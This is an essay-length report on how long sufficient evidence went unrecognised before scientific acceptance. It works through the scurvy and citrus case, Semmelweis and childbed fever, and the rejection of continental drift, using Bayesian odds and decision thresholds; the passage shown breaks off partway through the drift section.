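# How long sufficient evidence went unrecognised before major scientific acceptance

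## What would count as sufficient evidence that went unrecognised?

Scientists sometimes accept a conclusion decades after somebody recorded the observations that support it. The standard examples are continental drift, the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers and handwashing in maternity wards. Sociologists have written about such cases since the 1960s, and the information scientist Eugene Garfield first used the term "delayed recognition" for them in 1980, according to Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*. If the evidence was already in print, a better reasoner could have drawn the conclusion earlier, and the length of the delay gives some idea of how much earlier. But that estimate depends on the evidence having been sufficient at the time, which is harder to establish than most retellings suggest.

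Scurvy, a disease of long sea voyages that rots the gums and often kills, shows how hard it can be to judge whether evidence was sufficient. In May 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took twelve sailors who had it, gave them all the same diet and tested six remedies, each on two men, according to his *Treatise* on scurvy (1753). Two of the men ate two oranges and a lemon a day. They improved fastest, Lind wrote, and one of them was fit for duty after six days, when the fruit ran out. The Royal Navy did not issue lemon juice on a large scale until 1795. Ulrich Tröhler, in a commentary for the James Lind Library, quotes a later verdict that this lag was "one of the most foolish episodes" in medical history. Tröhler disagrees, at least about the first thirty years. Lind's book was one of a great many on the subject, lemon juice was an old remedy, and Lind also recommended vegetables that probably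 did nothing.

### Five dates

The Navy's delay was 42 years counted from Lind's book and 48 counted from his trial. Earlier starting points give longer delays. *Vitamin C and Its Role in Periodontal Diseases* recounts that Vasco da Gama's crew bought oranges from Moorish traders in April 1498 and that, according to the ship's record, all the sick had recovered six days later. Counted from then, the delay was 297 years. *Scurvy*, a medical history in German, reproduces a 1735 passage in which the military physician Johann Kramer advised ships with scurvy on board to hurry to Portugal and cure their men with the juice of bitter oranges. Counted from that advice, the delay was 60 years.

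To compare one case with another, it helps to keep five dates apart.

| Date | Definition | Citrus and scurvy |
|---|---|---|
| Data date | Observers have made and recorded the observations that bear on the conclusion | 1498 for da Gama's crew, 1747 for Lind's trial |
| Hypothesis date | Someone first states the conclusion clearly enough to test it | 1735 at the latest |
| Sufficiency date | The recorded evidence makes the conclusion more probable than its rivals, for a careful reasoner who has all of it | Disputed, between 1747 and the mid-1780s |
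| Acceptance date | Most specialists in the field treat the conclusion as established | Long after 1795 |
| Adoption | Practice changes | 1795 |

The Navy adopted the remedy before doctors accepted it, which is the reverse of the usual order. According to *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, doctors disputed it for more than a century afterwards because nobody could explain why juice lost its power after boiling or contact with copper, or why limes worked less well than lemons.

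The same ambiguity affects a much-quoted statistic, that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) traces it to a paper by Balas and Boren (2000). Balas and Boren's own analysis gave 15.6 years from a landmark study to the use of its finding in half of clinical practice. The evidence took 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, which is close to acceptance, and another 9.3 years to be adopted. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found 23 papers that measured lags in health research but could compare few of them, because the papers measured from different starting points, such as a patent, ethical approval or first publication. Morris and colleagues also noted that correcting one component of Balas and Boren's sum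 would lengthen the 17 years to 23.

The interval between sufficient evidence and acceptance matters most for judging how much better reasoning would help. A long gap between the data and the hypothesis may also matter, if a better reasoner would have thought of the hypothesis sooner. The delay between acceptance and adoption depends more on budgets, habits and supply.

### Weighing the evidence

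Archives can usually supply the other four dates, but a sufficiency date takes a calculation, or at least an estimate. Bayes' rule gives the form of it. A reasoner starts with prior odds, the odds given to the hypothesis before counting the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Then:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

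Suppose a strange new idea starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, and three independent findings arrive with likelihood ratios of 20, 10 and 30. The first moves the odds to 1 to 50, the second to 1 to 5, and the third to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The evidence becomes sufficient with the third finding, when the odds pass even. A colleague who started at 1 to 10,000 would be at 0.6 to 1 after the same findings, or about 38%, and could keep doubting without making a logical error. Two careful people can therefore disagree about the year in which the evidence became sufficient, and a historian who names a year has assumed a prior, whether or not they state it.

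The multiplication is valid only if the findings are independent. If all three rest on one instrument, one collector's specimens or one unnoticed confounding factor, together they may multiply the odds by only 40 instead of 6,000. The odds then end at 40 to 1,000, a probability of about 4%. The two literatures look superficially alike because each has three supporting papers.

James Cook lost one man out of 118 to disease on his voyage of 1772 to 1775, and he gave much of the credit to malt wort, an infusion of malt that was cheap and easy to store. This persuaded the Admiralty, but his crews had also eaten fresh vegetables wherever they landed. Their good health was about as probable if the vegetables had prevented scurvy as if the wort had, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations was near 1.

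Likelihood ratios can also fall below 1. Because fresh fruit would not keep on a long cruise, Lind recommended a concentrate made by heating the juice for hours. Heat destroys much of the vitamin C, and the surgeons who tried the concentrate saw no benefit. To a reader who had never heard of vitamins, those failures counted against citrus itself. A result ten times more probable if citrus is useless than if it works would lower odds of 6 to 1 to 0.6 to 1.

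### Believing and acting

Evidence can be too weak to justify belief and still strong enough to justify a precaution. As *Rational decision making in medicine* puts it, the credibility of evidence lies on a continuum, while a decision is a matter of acting or not acting, and a threshold connects the two. Pauker and Kassirer derived the medical version in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *benefit* the net gain from acting if it is, and *cost* the loss from acting if it is not. Acting has a positive expected value when *p* × benefit is larger than (1 − *p*) × cost, which rearranges to:

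act when *p* > cost / (cost + benefit)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). If the trouble of handwashing counts as 1 unit of harm, and the benefit is 99 units when the hypothesis behind it is right, the threshold is 1%. Three overlapping findings left the idea at 4%, well above that, so a doctor could think it probably false and still have good reason to wash. The threshold rises to 50% when the harm equals the benefit, which is the only case in which acting on an idea requires the same evidence as believing it.

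The rule supports neglected ideas less than it first appears to. The Navy's medical board was inundated with proposals about scurvy, and a ship cannot carry every remedy that has a 4% chance of working, because each one takes the place of others. Citrus juice was also expensive. But Pauker and Kassirer's scheme has a second threshold, and when the probability falls between the two, the right course is to test before treating. In 1793 a British fleet carrying lemon juice preserved in alcohol reached Madras after nineteen weeks at sea with no scurvy, and Tröhler thinks this demonstration did much to persuade the Admiralty. It seems to have needed no science that Lind lacked. Disbelief alone was defensible, so if the Navy deserves blame for the middle decades of the century, it may be for being slow to run such a test.

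Doctors can also adopt a treatment before there is evidence that it works. According to a study cited by Morris and colleagues, doctors treating heart attacks gave the drug lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years without such evidence.

### Where a delay comes from

An inferential limit is a delay that occurs because people don't think of a hypothesis, connect the evidence or weigh it correctly. A social limit is a delay that occurs after the inference is available, when status, incentives, poor communication or boundaries between groups keep it from spreading. Mir and Ausloos summarise earlier versions of both ideas. In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber described scientists resisting new ideas because of the discoverer's standing or specialism. In 1972 Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if nobody could yet connect it logically to accepted knowledge.

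In other cases, the decisive data may not yet have existed, so nobody failed to recognise anything. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* makes a parallel point about technology: we should count a delay only from when an invention is technically possible and somebody will pay for it. For example, crews needed telescopes to read flag signals from other ships, which makes the arrival of flag signalling in the late 1700s less surprising. In science, we should likewise count the delay from the decisive observation, not the first suggestive one.

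Two questions help distinguish missing data, limits of inference and social causes. The first is whether a far better reasoner, given only the documents of the period, would have reached the conclusion. If that reasoner would have stayed undecided, the data were missing. Otherwise, the second question is whether anyone at the time had already reached the conclusion by sound argument. If nobody had, the limit was inferential. If somebody had and colleagues paid no attention, the limit was at least partly social.

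Scurvy is a mixed case. Lind treated 1,146 cases in his first two years at Haslar naval hospital and compared fruits and vegetables under controlled conditions, but he never published the numbers, so readers outside the hospital did not have them. He was also unsure what he had found. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues that he took scurvy for a disorder of digestion, and that the trial looks much less decisive in the context of the whole book than it does alone. By 1776, though, Sir John Pringle, the President of the Royal Society, suspected that evaporation had weakened the citrus juice, and he proposed further trials with purified juice. Pringle had great influence and an explanation that would have rescued citrus, yet he helped to make the reputation of malt wort as a remedy.

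### Hindsight and selection

Anyone who judges these cases already knows how they turned out, and this produces hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once one has learned it. In the classic experiments, published in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003), Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He also told some students that one of the four had happened, which for most of them was false. Students who were not told an outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, and students who were told the British had won put it at 57.2%. Over 24 such comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points on average, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about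 2. When Fischhoff asked a new group to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the gap was still 9.2 points.

Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected how relevant they judged the facts to be. Compared with students who knew no outcome, those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it slightly less. This may be the more serious effect for the history of science, because a historian chooses which old observations count as evidence. If knowing the answer doubled the apparent force of each of the three findings in the worked example, the correct ratios were 10, 5 and 15, the correct odds were 0.75 to 1, and the sufficiency date had not arrived.

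The size of the bias is open to question. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, of which one succeeded and two failed, most recently in 2025. In a related experiment closer to the subject of this report, Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people who saw a scientific result thought it less surprising than people who had to consider it as a possibility. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication of this finding in 2021, with 608 participants and a moderate effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

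The other trap is selection, because lists of neglected discoveries contain only ideas that turned out right. They leave out the sound ideas that colleagues accepted within a year and the many ideas that deserved rejection. *Disciplined iconoclasm* quotes Carl Sagan on the pioneers whom people laughed at: "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Even the listed cases often don't fit. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) took the first ten names from a popular list of ridiculed and vindicated scientists and judged that about a third fitted the description. J Harlen Bretz qualified because geologists scorned his theory of an ancient flood in Washington State for decades. Svante Arrhenius's examiners were cool about his theory of charged particles in solution, but leading chemists competed to work with him, so he didn't qualify. The post estimated that recognition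 took perhaps ten years on average and very rarely thirty. These figures are rough, since they come from one blogger's reading of short biographies, and the compiler of the list replied to it. Selection can also hide long delays, since the lists omit correct ideas that everyone still ignores.

To reconstruct a case fairly, a historian fixes a date and collects everything in print by then, including failed trials and the rival theories as their best advocates stated them. The historian gives more weight to what contemporaries wrote before the outcome than to what seems obvious now, and tries to explain how the question could have been settled the other way. Explaining the opposite outcome reduced hindsight bias in Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments but did not remove it. To guard against selection bias, the historian chooses cases by a rule set in advance, such as every treatment tried for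 one disease, and counts the failures as well as the successes.

Measured this way, the famous delay over scurvy is much shorter. A reader in 1753 had a trial of twelve men, two of whom had eaten citrus, along with some older reports of cures and competing treatises. In 1772 Lind added letters from four naval surgeons about 232 patients cured with fruit juices, though without comparison groups, and by the mid-1780s surgeons had figures from the American war. It seems defensible to say the evidence became sufficient between 1772 and 1785, which is 10 to 23 years before the Navy acted, rather than in 1753, 42 years before.

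## Why did handwashing take decades to win over doctors?

Childbed fever is a bacterial infection of the womb that can spread to the blood in the days after a birth. Until the late nineteenth century it killed thousands of women in European maternity hospitals. The documents support only parts of the popular story about the Hungarian obstetrician Ignaz Semmelweis. In that story, he discovered in Vienna in 1847 that doctors carried the disease on their hands from the dissecting room, proved it by making them wash, and lost his post because his seniors would not listen. The New York Review of Books credits him with revealing how professional eminence could breed "crass stupidity and bitter jealousy". But other doctors had made a similar discovery before him, his evidence that washing worked was better than his evidence for why, and the hospital seems to have kept the washing after he left.

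### Aberdeen and Boston

Alexander Gordon, a physician in Aberdeen, recorded the epidemics of childbed fever that began there in 1789 and published his findings in 1795. He observed that the fever struck only women whose doctor, midwife or nurse had already attended someone with it, according to Med-Chi's *Alexander Gordon*. Most doctors blamed harmful air, which would have struck women regardless of who delivered them. Gordon admitted to carrying the infection to a great number of women himself. He advised doctors and nurses to wash carefully and fumigate their clothes, according to Hektoen International, though he also bled and purged his patients, which can only have harmed them.

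Gordon's evidence was a table of 77 cases, many of which he could trace from one patient to the next. A busy midwife would have seen many cases whatever the cause, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many women other attendants delivered safely in the same months.

The Boston physician Oliver Wendell Holmes collected more such chains of cases and read his essay on them to a medical society in February 1843. *The Contagiousness of Puerperal Fever* argued that doctors and nurses frequently carried the disease from patient to patient. An 1855 review, *Puerperal Fever, as a Private Pestilence*, reports that few colleagues read the essay because the quarterly that printed it closed at the end of its first year, but that the Registrar General of England had adopted it as an authority. When Semmelweis began work, some of the profession, mostly in Britain, therefore already believed that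 attendants spread the disease. Holmes reprinted the essay in 1855 after two American professors, Meigs and Hodge, reopened the dispute.

### Two clinics in one hospital

Vienna's General Hospital opened its maternity clinic in 1784, and for almost four decades about 1% of the women died. In 1823 a new professor, Johann Klein, added the dissection of corpses to the training, and that year 7.5% died. The hospital opened a second clinic in 1833. Around 1840 it began sending all the medical students to the first clinic and all the student midwives, who did no dissections, to the second.

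In *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) checked Semmelweis's figures against one another and corrected several, including the second clinic's total for 1848. The other totals below are sums of the yearly figures Semmelweis published.

| Period | First clinic (doctors): deaths / births | Second clinic (midwives): deaths / births |
|---|---|---|
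| 1834–39, both kinds of student in both clinics | 1,041 / 16,440 (6.3%) | 668 / 10,669 (6.3%) |
| 1841–46, students separated | 1,989 / 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 / 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1848, chlorine washing in the first clinic | 45 / 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 / 3,219 (1.3%) |

If every woman between 1841 and 1846 had the same risk of dying in either clinic, and each death was independent of the others, the standard error of the difference between the two clinics' death rates would be 0.26 percentage points. The actual difference was 6.0 points, or 23 standard errors. Under those assumptions, the probability of a difference that large would be about 1 in 10<sup>115</sup>.

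That number overstates the evidence against chance, because deaths from an infection come in clusters. The first clinic's monthly death rate ranged from 0.5% to 31.4%. Treating each year as a single observation is safer. The first clinic had the higher rate in all six years, which would happen by luck 1 time in 64. A paired t-test, which also accounts for the size of the differences, gives a probability of about 1 in 700. Chance is still a poor explanation, but any other difference between the clinics could be the cause.

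The women in the two clinics probably did not differ much. The hospital assigned them to a clinic by the day of the week, which *Semmelweis's methodology from the modern stand-point* describes as randomisation in effect, though nobody realised it at the time. Semmelweis recorded two departures from it. Women dreaded the first clinic and tried to arrive on the other clinic's days, and the healthier ones may have managed this more often, which would exaggerate the gap in deaths. But the first clinic also sent patients to other wards en masse during bad epidemics, and their deaths did not count against it.

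### Eliminating the rival causes

Semmelweis became assistant in the first clinic in July 1846 and worked through the existing explanations. An unhealthy atmosphere should have affected both clinics equally, but Scholl (2012) points out in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* that defenders of this explanation had a reply. The atmosphere might be deadly only in combination with something local, such as bad air in one building. Semmelweis therefore printed a table showing that every calendar month had been healthy in some years and deadly in others. In ten more tables on overcrowding, he sorted 76 months by births and by deaths and found that mortality did not fall as crowding fell. He was probably wrong about overcrowding, because when Stang and colleagues confined the analysis to periods without mass transfers, the more crowded months did have higher mortality.

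The hospital had already run the best test of whether bad air in particular wards caused the deaths. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who visited in May 1847, reported that the authorities had once made the two clinics exchange wards, and that the deaths moved with the first clinic to its new rooms (translated in Kadar and Croft, 2020, *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*). If the cause moved with the clinic, it had to lie in the patients, the staff or what the staff did.

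Semmelweis had women in the first clinic give birth lying on their sides, as women in the second clinic did, and asked the priest who visited the dying to stop ringing his bell, in case fear was making women ill. Neither change helped. He also noticed that women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital rarely fell ill, although he never tabulated them separately. Nearly all women with a very long first stage of labour fell ill, and he estimated that staff and students had examined some of them at least thirty times. Both observations suggested that the examinations were making women ill.

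In March 1847 the pathologist Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. His body showed much the same changes as the bodies of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that the same material, which he called cadaverous particles, had killed them all. In mid-May he made everyone who entered the first clinic's wards wash their hands in a chlorine solution, which removed the smell of the corpses.

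His hypothesis also explained why mortality in the first clinic had dropped to 4.9% between November 1846 and March 1847, before handwashing began. Another doctor, Breit, held the assistant's post in those months, and he and his students rarely went to the morgue. Semmelweis took the post back on 20 March and resumed his dissections, and 57 of the 312 women who gave birth in April died.

### What the washing proved

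The results for 1847 were weak on their own. From January to March, without washing, 27 of 928 women died (2.9%), and from June to December, with washing, 56 of 1,841 died (3.0%). A reader who did not accept the explanation about Breit could reasonably see a bad spring between two ordinary periods. When Semmelweis's friend Ferdinand von Hebra announced the discovery that December, he made the death rate appear to fall from 18% to 2.45%. Kadar and Croft note that he used the year's two worst months as his baseline.

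*The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) reports that Semmelweis's chief, Klein, and Professor Levy in Copenhagen replied that his figures might reflect natural fluctuation. The announcement of his results was also premature because his method and theory were still changing. At first he required staff to wash with chlorine only when they entered the ward. In October 1847, after staff examined a woman with a suppurating cancer of the womb, 11 of the next 12 women they examined caught childbed fever. He then made staff wash between patients too, and widened his theory to include decaying matter from living people.

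The figures for 1848 were much better. Stang and colleagues calculated that the clinic would have had to transfer another 360 dying women to hide a death rate as high as that of 1846. But mortality in the midwives' clinic also fell by about two-thirds from its earlier average, although nobody there washed with chlorine while Semmelweis was assistant. If the first clinic's rate had fallen only in the same proportion, it would have been 3.4%, or about 121 deaths instead of 45. Washing probably saved many lives that year, but fewer than the fall from 9.9% to 1.3% suggests.

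In 1850, after Wieger had published the yearly figures up to 1848, an editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* repeated the argument that the fall in deaths could be a natural fluctuation, noting how capriciously epidemics of childbed fever came and went. By then Semmelweis had the data for a good answer. Between January 1841 and May 1847, the first clinic's death rate never stayed below 5% for more than four months in a row. After handwashing began, it stayed below 5% for 22 months in a row. But showing this required the full monthly series, which he didn't publish until his 1861 book.

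Scholl argues that Semmelweis's results support the claim that washing prevented deaths but don't show that corpses supplied the cause, since the chlorine could in principle have acted as a medicine that passed from the doctor's hands to the patient. To test the cause directly, Semmelweis put pus and other diseased fluids into the wombs of nine rabbits, and seven developed changes like those in the affected women. But he had no untreated rabbits for comparison, and he used far more material than a fingernail could carry. His opponent Friedrich Scanzoni thought it trivial that such treatment made animals ill. Wieger, who fully accepted the theory, failed to infect any rabbits. A second series of experiments in 1850 gave ambiguous results, and the professor who ran it advised Semmelweis to continue the clinical trial instead.

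### One cause or thirty

Semmelweis claimed more than this evidence supported. He held that decaying animal matter caused every case of childbed fever, and he eventually defined the disease that way, so a fever with any other cause did not count as childbed fever. If staff had brought in no such matter from outside, he could attribute the case to tissue decaying inside the woman's own body, so it is hard to see what observation would have counted against him.

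Doctors of the time defined a disease by its symptoms or by the damage visible after death, and expected it to have many causes. Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis as assistant in 1849, listed thirty causes of childbed fever, with infection from corpses as number 28. The clinics' records gave some support to the idea that corpses were not the only cause. In 1842, before anyone used chlorine, 7.6% of the women in the midwives' clinic died, though its students never dissected. Braun said that he enforced washing strictly in the first clinic from 1849 to 1852, and 3.4% of the women there still died, not much below the midwives' clinic's 3.9% in the early 1840s. If he was telling the truth, washing removed the first clinic's extra deaths but did not prevent most of the deaths that occurred in both clinics.

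Philosophers of science still disagree about how well Semmelweis reasoned. Scholl finds a consistent method in his tables, which many editors had cut as repetitive. Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues that he was not the excellent reasoner philosophers take him for, so his long rejection is no great puzzle. According to Kadar and Croft, she argues this partly on the grounds that he had twice before announced a sole cause and had to change it. They reply that he published no earlier versions and that only his list of sources for the decaying matter grew. They seem to be right about the chronology, but this doesn't justify his claim of a single cause. He ruled out most of the rival explanations well, but then claimed much more than he had shown by doing so.

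Levy also objected that the trace of matter under a doctor's nails was too small to kill anyone. Doctors could have answered this in 1848, because they knew that a trace of material from a smallpox sore could start smallpox. Gordon had compared childbed fever to smallpox in 1795, and an agent that multiplied inside the body would have explained the chains of cases in Aberdeen and Boston as well as the Vienna deaths. Semmelweis knew that British doctors thought the disease contagious, but he attributed their lower mortality to the separation of British maternity hospitals from dissecting rooms. The limit on both sides seems to have been inferential, since the observations were in print but neither Semmelweis nor his critics put them together.

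### Publication, pride and politics

Semmelweis hated writing and left others to announce his work, according to Ehrentheil (1977). He lectured on it in Vienna in May 1850, moved to Budapest that October, and published his long, repetitive book in 1861. Kadar and Croft found his 1848 results in Wieger's article of April 1849, although Lynøe and colleagues write that the results stayed unpublished until the book. News of his work still reached America, where in January 1852 a notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, called his evidence that attendants carried the disease "overwhelming".

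Semmelweis's manner probably does not explain the early resistance to handwashing. The open letters he wrote to opponents late in life were offensive. In one, translated in Sinclair's *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (1909), he told an eminent professor to accept his teaching if the professor wanted to save what was left of his own reputation. But his critics had made their main objections by 1850, and colleagues from his Vienna years remembered him as genial and good company. *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* calls the story that his character led doctors to reject his work a myth of the last forty years.

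Pride and politics probably mattered in Vienna. A doctor who accepted the theory had to accept that he had killed patients and that midwives were safer. Gustav Michaelis, the director of the maternity hospital in Kiel, accepted it, realised that he had infected his own niece, and killed himself. In Vienna, younger professors who wanted more influence in the medical school used Semmelweis's success against Klein, a close ally of the ruling Habsburgs. One of them, Joseph Skoda, persuaded the faculty to set up a commission of inquiry that left Klein out, but Klein protested and the ministry stopped it. Semmelweis lost his post in March 1849. An independent inquiry was needed to test the fluctuation argument, so this episode is the clearest social delay in the case.

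Yet the clinic's staff seem to have kept washing their hands. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract*, calculated how many women would have died between April 1849 and December 1853 at the rate Semmelweis had achieved. The first clinic under Braun had 66 more deaths than that. A return to the 1846 rate would have meant 2,208 more. Although Braun rejected the theory in print, he kept the practice and even tightened it by barring any student who had touched a corpse from examining women on the same day.

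Maternal mortality in the first clinic rose to 9.1% in 1854. Lynøe and colleagues link this to half-hearted handwashing. But mortality in the midwives' clinic also rose that year, to 6.2%, so a more dangerous strain may have reached both clinics.

This history fits badly with the "Semmelweis reflex", a popular label for automatically rejecting new evidence because it contradicts an established belief. Klein, Levy and the Paris editorial gave reasons, some of them good, and Braun accepted the strongest part of the evidence. The label depends on the heroic version of the story, which spread widely. Dysology (2017), a blog that collects such errors, criticises even the professional debunker Ben Goldacre for repeating it without question.

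### Pasteur, Lister and Koch

Opinion in Vienna was shifting before anyone had identified the germ. Braun advised Carl Mayrhofer, an assistant appointed in 1862, to look for airborne organisms as the source of the disease. By 1864 Joseph Späth, whom Semmelweis had counted among his main opponents, had come to agree with him. Späth remarked that nearly all obstetricians were now convinced, though few admitted it openly. That is one man's impression, but it suggests that obstetricians accepted the idea privately well before they did so publicly.

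Germ theory then supplied the explanation Semmelweis had lacked. Louis Pasteur proposed that microorganisms cause infectious diseases, whereas earlier doctors had thought that disease produced the microorganisms. Robert Koch's work on anthrax gave criteria for proving that a particular organism causes a particular illness. About thirty years after handwashing began in Vienna, Pasteur grew streptococcus bacteria from the blood of a woman with childbed fever. The finding explained how a trace of matter could kill, and why it could come from a corpse, a living patient or a dirty sponge. It also showed that Semmelweis had been wrong to blame decaying matter.

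The reception of Joseph Lister's work gives some idea of how much the theory mattered. Lister, a surgeon, used antiseptics against wound infection, and in 1870 he published a comparison of 75 patients, with earlier patients as controls. According to Lynøe and colleagues, surgeons accepted his method fairly quickly, even though Semmelweis had had thousands of patients and a second clinic for comparison. They give two reasons. Lister published after Pasteur, and he sprayed the air above the wound, which suited the older belief in bad air and did not blame surgeons' hands. His case therefore doesn't show how much a better theory helped and how much a more comfortable one did. Lister does not seem to have been completing Semmelweis's work, since Lerner notes in *Searching for Semmelweis* that he said it had not influenced him.

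### Dividing the delay

The length of the delay depends on which conclusion doctors were slow to accept. There was hardly any delay in accepting that bacteria cause childbed fever, because the decisive data came only with Pasteur's cultures. Vienna's hospital had no microscope powerful enough to detect the organisms until about 1865. In 1849, an excellent reasoner might have suspected a living agent but could not have proved that one was responsible.

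By early 1849, someone who knew the monthly figures, the separation of the students and the exchange of wards had enough evidence for the narrower conclusion that washing after dissections saves lives. The delay from then was about 15 years if it ended with Späth's remark, or about 30 if it ended with Pasteur's cultures. A good part of it came from Semmelweis's weak argument. He let others announce the poorest results first, held back the monthly series that answered his critics, and tied a sound practice to a claim about all cases that he could not support. Social causes, chiefly Klein's resistance to an inquiry and the guilt that came with accepting the conclusion, probably account for much of the rest. The lack of a theory made all of these problems worse, because without one a careful doctor could not tell which parts of Semmelweis's claim to keep.

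Gordon's conclusion that attendants carry the disease took the longest to be accepted, more than eighty years. It also had the thinnest evidence, and it's hard to name a year before Holmes's essay when that evidence became sufficient.

Doctors should have washed their hands despite this uncertainty. The first clinic delivered 4,010 women in 1846, and closing that year's gap with the midwives' clinic would have saved about 347 of them. A doctor who gave Semmelweis only one chance in twenty of being right could still expect washing in chlorine solution to save about 17 women a year, far more than enough to justify doing it. Unlike a remedy for scurvy, the basin did not take up space needed for another treatment.

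## Why was continental drift rejected for forty years?

Continental drift is the slow movement of the continents, which sit on rigid plates that move 3 to 10 centimetres a year on average. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. Geologists debated his theory in the 1920s, and most American geologists rejected it. The profession as a whole accepted it only in the late 1960s. The usual explanation is that nobody knew of a force that could move continents. The historian Naomi Oreskes calls this explanation false in *Continental Drift*. Much of her argument holds up, but Wegener also made serious mistakes, and the observations that convinced nearly everyone date from the 1950s and 1960s.

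### Wegener's evidence

Geologists already knew that widely separated continents shared fossils. Lumen Learning's *Reading* gives the example of *Glossopteris*, a plant that grew in South America, Africa, India, Australia and Antarctica. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess explained such similarities by proposing a southern supercontinent, parts of which had collapsed to form the ocean floor. Many Americans followed James Dwight Dana, who held that the continents and oceans had always been where they are now.

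Wegener (1922), in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane*, recalled that he noticed the matching Atlantic coasts in 1910 but dismissed drift as improbable. In the autumn of 1911 he chanced on a summary of the fossil evidence for a land connection between Brazil and Africa, and in January 1912 he gave his first lecture on drift. *Geological Tests of the Hypothesis of Continental Drift* lists eleven forerunners, from Francis Bacon in 1620 to Howard Baker in 1911, but none started a serious debate, so 1912 is a reasonable date for the hypothesis.

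Wegener's argument depended on isostasy, the principle that the Earth's crust floats on denser material below. Surveyors had found that a deficit of mass underground balances the visible mass of a mountain range. If continents float because their rock is light, a continent cannot sink to the bottom of an ocean. Wegener concluded that if the continents had once been connected, they must have moved sideways, because the connecting land could not have sunk.

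The table gives a rough judgement of how far each kind of evidence favoured drift over its two main rivals.

| Evidence | Over sunken land bridges | Over fixed continents and oceans |
|---|---|---|
| Matching coastlines | Moderately | Moderately |
| Shared fossils | Hardly at all | Strongly, until geologists proposed narrow links in 1933 |
| Matching rocks and mountain belts | Moderately | Moderately to strongly |
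| Traces of ancient ice | Strongly | Strongly |
| Isostasy | Strongly | Not at all |

Critics attacked every line of evidence. Krill's (2011) *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* reprints long extracts from both sides, though its commentary openly favours Wegener's. The Yale geologist Chester Longwell answered the argument from matching coastlines by noting that Australia also seems to fit the Arabian Sea, so such a fit could be an accident. His colleague Charles Schuchert found that Wegener's reconstruction left gaps and mismatches of up to 1,500 miles. Schuchert also calculated that the two sides of the Atlantic shared no more than 5% of their fossil species, when they should have shared 50 to 75% if they had been a single landmass.

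The best match between rocks across the Atlantic was a pair of folded mountain belts, one at the Cape in South Africa and the other south of Buenos Aires. If the continents had never moved, a range 6,700 kilometres long would have to lie sunk between them. Wegener compared the evidence to a torn newspaper, whose pieces belong together if the edges fit and the lines of print run across the tear. He counted six such matches across the Atlantic. If each were ten times more probable under drift than under rival theories, and all six were independent, they would multiply the odds in favour of drift by a million. But one of them, a supposed match between ice-age deposits on the two sides of the North Atlantic, was wrong, and the British geologist Philip Lake objected that the Cape folds turn north before they reach the coast.

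The traces of ice were harder to explain away. Around 300 million years ago, ice sheets covered parts of South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. The Canadian glacial geologist Arthur Coleman, who rejected drift, described Indian deposits as close to the equator as 17 degrees north. The ice there had probably reached sea level and had carried boulders 750 miles northwards, away from the equator. Meanwhile, tropical plants were forming coal in Europe and North America. Land bridges could not explain this, because extra land in the ocean would not put an ice sheet in the tropics.

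In 1921 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit found that, on a map with the continents joined, all the glaciated areas fitted inside the 45th parallel south. In 1924 Wegener and the climatologist Wladimir Köppen added coal, salt, gypsum and desert sandstone to such a map. The main coal belt lay 90 degrees from the centre of the ice, where the equator should have been. The coal's position was an independent test of the map, because Wegener had placed the South Pole where the ice was.

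Even this evidence had problems in the 1920s. Coleman argued that the interior of such a large continent would have been too dry for enough snow to fall. American geologists had also reported glacial deposits of the same age near Boston and in Colorado, which on Wegener's map lay 10 to 20 degrees from the equator. Wegener admitted that such deposits, if truly glacial, would be in "flagrant contradiction" to his theory, and he predicted that they would turn out to be something else. Later work proved him right, but a reader in 1928 still had to count the deposits as evidence against his theory.

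### Du Toit's comparison

In 1923 du Toit spent five months in South America on a grant from the Carnegie Institution of Washington, comparing its rocks with those he knew in South Africa. His 1927 book listed similarities between the two, and Schuchert counted 51 of them. That count makes the case look stronger than it was, since many of the items describe the same few rock sequences and several are only features that both continents lack.

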